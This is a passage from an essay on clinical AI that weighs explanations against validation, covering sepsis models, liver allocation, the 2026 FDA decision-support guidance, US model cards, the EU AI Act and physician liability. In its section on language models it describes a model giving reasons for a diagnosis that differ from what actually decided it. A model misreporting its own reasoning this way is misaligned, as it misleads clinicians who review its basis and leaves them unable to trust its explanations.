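Critics of the validation-first position reply that no trial can cover every hospital, scanner and future year. Experience with the original Epic model supports this. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many. A test done before the pandemic could not have included COVID-19 patients.

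Supporters of validation can answer that hospitals should test systems locally and keep testing them. Blackman and Veerapen also point out that an explanation doesn't guarantee a system will work elsewhere, because a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation.

Local tests are much less informative about unusual patients. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 5,000 people, 50 of whom have a rare condition, and the system is right about all 50. Its error rate for that condition could still plausibly be as high as 6%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of patients. If the system were instead wrong about half of the 50, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, and the hospital might not notice.

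An average can also hide poor results in a large group. In the Boston study, the AUC was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. Part of the overall figure probably came from ranking older patients above younger ones, which doesn't help a nurse decide which of two 80-year-olds is in danger.

An explanation can sometimes fill a gap in validation by helping with a patient unlike those in the tests. If a nurse sees that a sepsis alert depended mainly on a fast pulse, and she knows that the patient has just used an inhaler that speeds up the heart, she has a good reason to doubt the alert that she couldn't have got from the model's average accuracy. But the explanation has to be faithful and she has to act on it, and experiments with current methods give little assurance of either.

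### When people are owed reasons

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. In their example, a system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never need them. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and a more accurate prediction would not fully resolve their disagreement.

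Holm argues that decisions doctors and patients make together often require an explanation. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch in which a black-box system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the woman needs that information to make an informed choice.

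Durán and Jongsma would reply that the problem is the lack of choice. The system could rank several treatments and give the risks of each, and the doctor could discuss them with the patient. This answers much of Holm's objection, since most of what the patient needs is medical evidence about the operations. But she also needs to know what the ranking is based on. If the system ranks treatments only by how long patients live, and she cares more about avoiding major surgery, the top recommendation may be wrong for her. Explaining the system's goal would be enough to show this, without anyone having to trace the calculation.

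The case for explanations is strongest when patients compete for a scarce resource. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, discuss systems that help decide who gets a donated liver. They agree that accuracy matters, because better predictions help direct each organ to where it will do the most good. But they argue that the procedure must be fair as well as the result, which requires accountability, transparency and protection against bias.

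Suppose a hospital refuses a man a liver transplant because a program predicts that he would not live long after the operation. The program may have used an incorrect blood test, and he could appeal if he knew. It may also have used his address, because people from his district tend to receive poor care after surgery, and then the prediction could be accurate but still unfair to him. The program's AUC would not reveal either problem, because it only measures how well the program ranks patients overall.

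Disappointing experiments with clinicians don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on explanations making doctors more accurate. The explanations must be faithful, though, since a plausible but false reason would lead the man to appeal against the wrong thing. A published formula is therefore a better choice than a black box with a post hoc explanation. American hospitals already rank many liver patients with such a formula, based mainly on blood tests.

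The argument applies to a limited part of medicine, because an ordinary diagnosis doesn't take anything away from another patient. A program that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans does ration care, though. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy before explanations in medical cases such as stroke diagnosis, but valued explanations more in criminal justice. That seems sensible, because a stroke patient and her doctor want the same result, while a defendant may need to challenge the decision. Someone waiting for a liver shares the stroke patient's interest in accuracy and the defendant's interest in being able to challenge the decision.

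### What thorough validation includes and what it misses

To rely on validation, a hospital would need the developer to validate the system externally at several hospitals and compare it with a simpler, readable model. The developer would report false alarms and missed cases as well as the AUC, with separate figures by age, sex, ethnicity, ward and type of equipment. The hospital would then run the system silently on its own patients and use the results to decide when the system should raise an alert.

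After that, a randomised trial would compare patients' health with and without the system. Once the system was in use, staff would monitor its errors and repeat the tests whenever the software, the equipment or the mix of patients changed.

These steps would catch many spurious correlations. A classifier that relied on features identifying the hospital would probably do worse at a new hospital. A trial can also reveal a problem that nobody has identified. If a sepsis model only flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, patients will not receive antibiotics any sooner, and the trial will show this even if nobody knows which inputs the model uses.

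Classifiers that rely on other shortcuts would pass many of the tests. One that relied on chest drains, for example, could also do well at new hospitals. Separate results for patients without drains would reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded which patients had them. The problem could also go undetected in a trial if few patients had an untreated collapsed lung.

Errors in the labels are even harder to detect. In the studies of Epic's new model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given or ordered antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, she would count as not having it, and a model that also missed it would appear to be correct.

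The timing of the label can be wrong too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met the standard definition of sepsis. If they were right, a model that perfectly predicted the label one hour ahead would have an AUC of 1 but warn clinicians six hours late.

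Monitoring becomes harder once alerts change treatment. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and early antibiotics prevent organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm. Conversely, Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition, so a patient could count as a correctly predicted case partly because the model raised an alert.

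## Clinical acceptance: what regulators require and what clinicians use

Acceptance of a medical AI system can mean that a regulator allows its sale, that clinicians are willing to use it, or that they rely on it appropriately. One kind of acceptance doesn't guarantee another. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model before outside researchers found how many cases it missed. The Copenhagen dispatchers seldom responded adequately to alerts from a system they knew had performed well.

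### When American software escapes device regulation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can check the basis for its advice. This gives developers an incentive to make their software explain its advice, but does not require them to.

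The agency's current reading of the law is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not legally binding. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, clinical guidelines or published studies.
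3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The classifier that scored the invented woman's X-ray would be a device because it analyses an image, and even a perfectly faithful explanation could not exempt it. But if a radiologist looked at the X-ray and typed "white patch at base of right lung" into the woman's record, another program that combined that report with her fever and cough to suggest a list of tests might be exempt.

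A program that fails the test can still be sold, but it must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include a review before sale. Explanation is thus a partial alternative to official checking under the law, since a developer can avoid the FDA's review if doctors can do the review themselves.

### A mammogram program that fails the test

One example in the guidance is a program that uses a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options for her doctor. It doesn't use the mammogram image or tell the doctor what to do. The decision isn't urgent, so the doctor has time to think. The developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and supplies a summary of its performance.

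The FDA would still regulate this program as a device, because the doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendations. She doesn't know what information it takes from the record or from the radiologist's report. She also can't see how the 100,000 cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or whether the developer tested the program on separate cases, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. Nothing shows her which variables most influenced the recommendations.

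To gain the exemption, the developer would have to describe the evidence better and give some explanation of the model's output. The developer might offer a list of weighted factors as the explanation, but the guidance does not require proof that such a list is faithful to the model. In the Australian intensive care interviews, two methods produced conflicting lists for the same patient, and the guidance includes nothing about how to choose between such lists.

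The guidance also sets no standard for how well doctors must catch errors, though it mentions that some developers may need usability testing. At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that doctors can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A developer can therefore satisfy the agency by supplying the right information, even if doctors who see it do no better at rejecting wrong advice.

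### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous version of this guidance dates from 2022. *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a page by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces its text. Congress has not changed the four conditions since 2022, but the FDA now applies them more leniently.

| | 2022 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A single risk score | Makes the software a device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
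| A single diagnosis or treatment | Makes the software a device | The same leniency applies if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| An urgent decision | Fails the conditions on professional judgement and independent review | Counts only against independent review |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |

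Under the old version, a program that estimated a patient's risk of a stroke or heart attack was a device, however well the developer explained it. The FDA now intends not to regulate such a program if it predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

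The 2022 guidance justified its strictness on the grounds that people are more likely to accept a single answer without question than a list of options. The 2026 discussion of automation bias leaves this out. Contrary to that claim, the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list. The old distinction between single answers and lists may therefore have been a poor way to decide which programs needed official checking.

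The drawback of this greater leniency is that more programs can now reach doctors without an FDA review, provided the doctors can review the advice themselves, while developers may describe the algorithm in more general terms. The FDA also now recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. That should make explanations easier to use, but in the experiments with written reasons, even clear explanations often led people to accept wrong answers.

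For urgent alarms, the FDA's position fits the priorities of the Australian intensive care staff who put accuracy before explanation. Both versions of the FDA's guidance treat a program that raises a sepsis alarm as a medical device, so its developer can't avoid regulation by adding a list of reasons. The nurse who receives the alarm has little time to study those reasons.

### Language models and the "basis" for a recommendation

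At the March briefing, the FDA official said that software using a large language model may meet the condition on independent review if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance also includes a program that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may give just one diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. Language models can do this, so a company might be able to sell one for diagnosis without an FDA review.

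Much depends on whether "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation or whatever the software relied on to produce it. In older decision-support programs these are often the same. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software matches the records of patients with kidney failure to published treatment guidelines. The doctor can read the guidelines, see which criteria her patient met, and find out whether any expected information was missing. Because the program did nothing else to reach its recommendation, she has reviewed both the medical grounds and how the software applied them.

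The reasons a language model gives can differ from what determined its answer. In the invented case, the night doctor's note decided the diagnosis, but the model gave only the patient's symptoms as its reasons. A doctor who reviewed those reasons would have checked whether they were medically sound, but not how the model reached the diagnosis.

Parts of the guidance do point towards an explanation of the model, such as the recommendation that developers identify the inputs and help doctors understand how the software's logic was "applied for the patient". But a developer could list the whole patient record as the input, which would include the night doctor's note without revealing that the note decided the answer. The FDA has not explained how a developer should show that a language model's written reasons are the ones it used. A good explanation of the disease, with sources, might be enough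 for the exemption.

### The disclosure rule for hospital records

Another American rule requires facts about a tool as a whole instead of reasons for each output. Since January 2025, companies that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with federally certified health-record software have had to give users a set of facts often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items, which include the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, training data, validation method, performance and known risks. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

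Almost all of this information describes the evidence behind a model. A doctor could learn from it that a sepsis model had never been tested on children, but not why the model raised an alert for a particular patient. It could still have helped the hospitals that bought Epic's original sepsis model, years before the rule existed. If they had read that the model learned from billing codes and from the time doctors began treatment, some might have tested it before switching it on.

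The federal health IT office (ONC) has withdrawn the model card requirement. *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* (Reed Smith) reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria that record software must meet (Covington, 2026, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*). The final rule removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

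The new rule came out on 28 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, 27 December, with a few provisions taking effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the disclosure requirement therefore remains formally in force for only a few more weeks.

The objection about clinical utility is partly right, because a doctor treating a patient is unlikely to open a document with 31 items. But the cards are most likely to help the staff who choose a hospital's software and decide how to test it. The agency proposed the repeal within a year of the requirement taking effect, which left little time to find out whether these staff used the cards. Some developers will still have a reason to publish similar facts, because the FDA recommends that they describe the data and validation results to doctors if they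 want a program to qualify for the exemption.

### What European law gives doctors and patients

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system has given a spot on a patient's lung an 87% probability of being cancer. She also has a heat map, but when the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she realises that neither the number nor the map gives her an answer she can pass on.

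The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies many medical AI systems as "high-risk" because they are regulated as medical devices. Their makers must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. This information mainly describes the evidence and the system as a whole. The instructions must also describe any features the system has that help to explain an output, but the Act doesn't prescribe heat maps or any other method.

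The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people assigned to this must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Awareness of this bias may not be enough, because wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram test by Dratsch and colleagues.

As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave makers of high-risk AI in such products until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that deadline to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

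Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for particular listed uses of high-risk systems. These include sorting emergency patients, handling emergency calls and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, so a patient of the Copenhagen dispatchers might have a claim. Software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not listed, so the woman with the spot on her lung might not have one. Ankolekar describes the right more broadly, as a duty towards anyone affected by a high-risk system.

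People who do have the right can ask for a clear account of the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The account must cover the individual decision, but it need not explain which parts of the input led to the system's output. A hospital might reasonably answer that the system gave the patient a low priority, that a nurse agreed after examining him, and that his breathing and blood pressure were normal.

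The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions "based solely on automated processing". But in medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision, so most clinical AI falls outside this rule. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation.

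The paradox would matter most to someone like the man who was refused a liver because of a program's prediction. If a doctor glanced at the score and signed the refusal, the hospital could say that a person had decided. The man would then have a weaker claim to learn about the program's logic, even if the doctor had added nothing to its prediction.

A legal right also does not ensure that the patient understands the answer. Ankolekar cites findings that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. She suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are. The radiologist could explain most of this without knowing how the classifier reached 87%, but she would need the developer's test results to tell the patient whether that number is reliable.

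### What clinicians use without an explanation

Many clinicians already use AI. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians said they used some form of it in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. About one in five used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis. The survey is two years old, and the tools and their use have changed quickly since.

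Many of these tools are black boxes, which suggests that physicians will use a model without an explanation, at least for some tasks. A doctor who asks a language model to write up a consultation can check the note against her memory without knowing why the model chose a particular phrase. A mistake may also be easy to correct before it affects the patient, although a wrong dose in a note she signed without reading could do serious harm.

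Diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor may not know the answer. Doctors may therefore want stronger grounds for trusting diagnostic tools, which would explain the lower figure for diagnosis. But it could equally mean that fewer hospitals had bought these tools or that fewer specialities needed them, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

Medical reference tools are an intermediate case. A physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* habitually relied on UpToDate, a reference work many doctors consult for treatment advice. "I don't even really check who wrote it or their credentials," the physician said, adding that it could effectively be written by AI and that they would treat an AI recommendation in much the same way.

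The physician trusted the source because it had a good reputation and because they used it regularly. That is reasonable for a reference work with named editors and a long record, but a new AI system with a similar layout has not earned the same trust. Citations may also encourage trust. The dermatology physicians who used CORA did not need to know how it worked, but they followed its advice more readily when a cited source seemed to confirm the answer.

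The adoption of hospital-wide systems is weaker evidence of what clinicians will accept, because the staff who receive the alerts rarely choose the software. The spread of Epic's revised sepsis model shows that hospitals will install a model they cannot easily inspect, but their nurses may not trust it and may silence most of its alerts.

On this evidence, clinicians do not need an explanation of the model for many kinds of use. They seem to accept easy checking, a trusted source or a supporting citation instead. It is less clear that they would accept an unexplained recommendation for a risky treatment if they had none of these. Even the relaxed senior doctor in the Australian study would not have let the intensive care tool choose a drug or a dose.

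### Who answers for the error

In the legal interviews, researchers spoke with 10 American physicians, from second-year trainees to experienced doctors. They showed each physician a mock-up of a patient-record system that recommended drugs and doses, with a short explanation. They then asked what could go wrong and what would make the physician more or less confident. They left the law out of their questions to see whether the physicians would bring it up themselves.

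Every physician worried that doctors would follow the system without thinking, which could amount to negligence. One gave the example of a doctor who could miss a heart attack by treating a patient's chest pain only as acid reflux because the system suggested it. Another admitted that it would be tempting to stop thinking on a busy day.

They were also unsure how to protect themselves. One physician felt more comfortable prescribing an unfamiliar drug after speaking to a specialist and recording the conversation, even though "it's still 100% on me". Nobody could say whether consulting an AI system would offer similar protection. Another physician worried about having to record why she had rejected a recommendation, since a lawyer might later ask which guidelines she had relied on and how well she knew them.

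For this purpose, a doctor needs a medical reason that she can write in the record and defend later, such as a guideline's advice for patients with reduced kidney function. The physicians looked for explanations in the patient's record, other doctors' notes and references they already trusted, as well as in the box labelled "explanation".

An explanation could also increase a doctor's legal risk. Suppose a heat map highlighted the word PORTABLE and she prescribed antibiotics anyway. A lawyer could argue that the warning was on her screen. Without the map, she could have said she had no way of knowing that the system relied on that word. Courts may not agree, but a doctor who fears this argument might prefer a system that doesn't explain its output.

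In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, nine of the ten physicians said they would read the patient summary first, then check their thinking against a standard medical algorithm, and look at the AI recommendation last. This order could help them form an independent opinion, but most of them would disregard the system completely if its recommendation differed from that opinion, because following it might expose them to liability.

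That habit would waste much of the benefit of an accurate system. In Microsoft's study, the system solved 83% of the hard cases, while physicians with reference materials solved 36%. If both had faced the same 100 cases, the system would have been right in at least 47 that the physician got wrong. A physician who rejected its answer whenever they disagreed would still solve only 36. If she always followed it, she would solve 83, but she would add nothing to its accuracy and would be responsible for all 17 of its errors.

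The physicians' fears may not match the law. Earlier research found that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, and that changing the law does little to alter their perception of it. Ten interviews about an imaginary system can't show how doctors will behave after using a real one for a year, but they do show why better explanations alone may not change what doctors do. A physician could find the system's reasons convincing and still overrule it because her usual treatment is easier to defend.

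Legal scholars disagree about who should be liable. The American Medical Association stated in 2019 that clinicians should not carry full liability for harm caused by an autonomous AI system's diagnosis if they would not be comfortable making that diagnosis themselves. Some scholars would divide liability among physicians, developers and hospitals. If developers carried more of the liability, physicians would have less need for explanations to protect themselves legally, and developers would have a stronger financial motive to find spurious correlations in the system before selling it.
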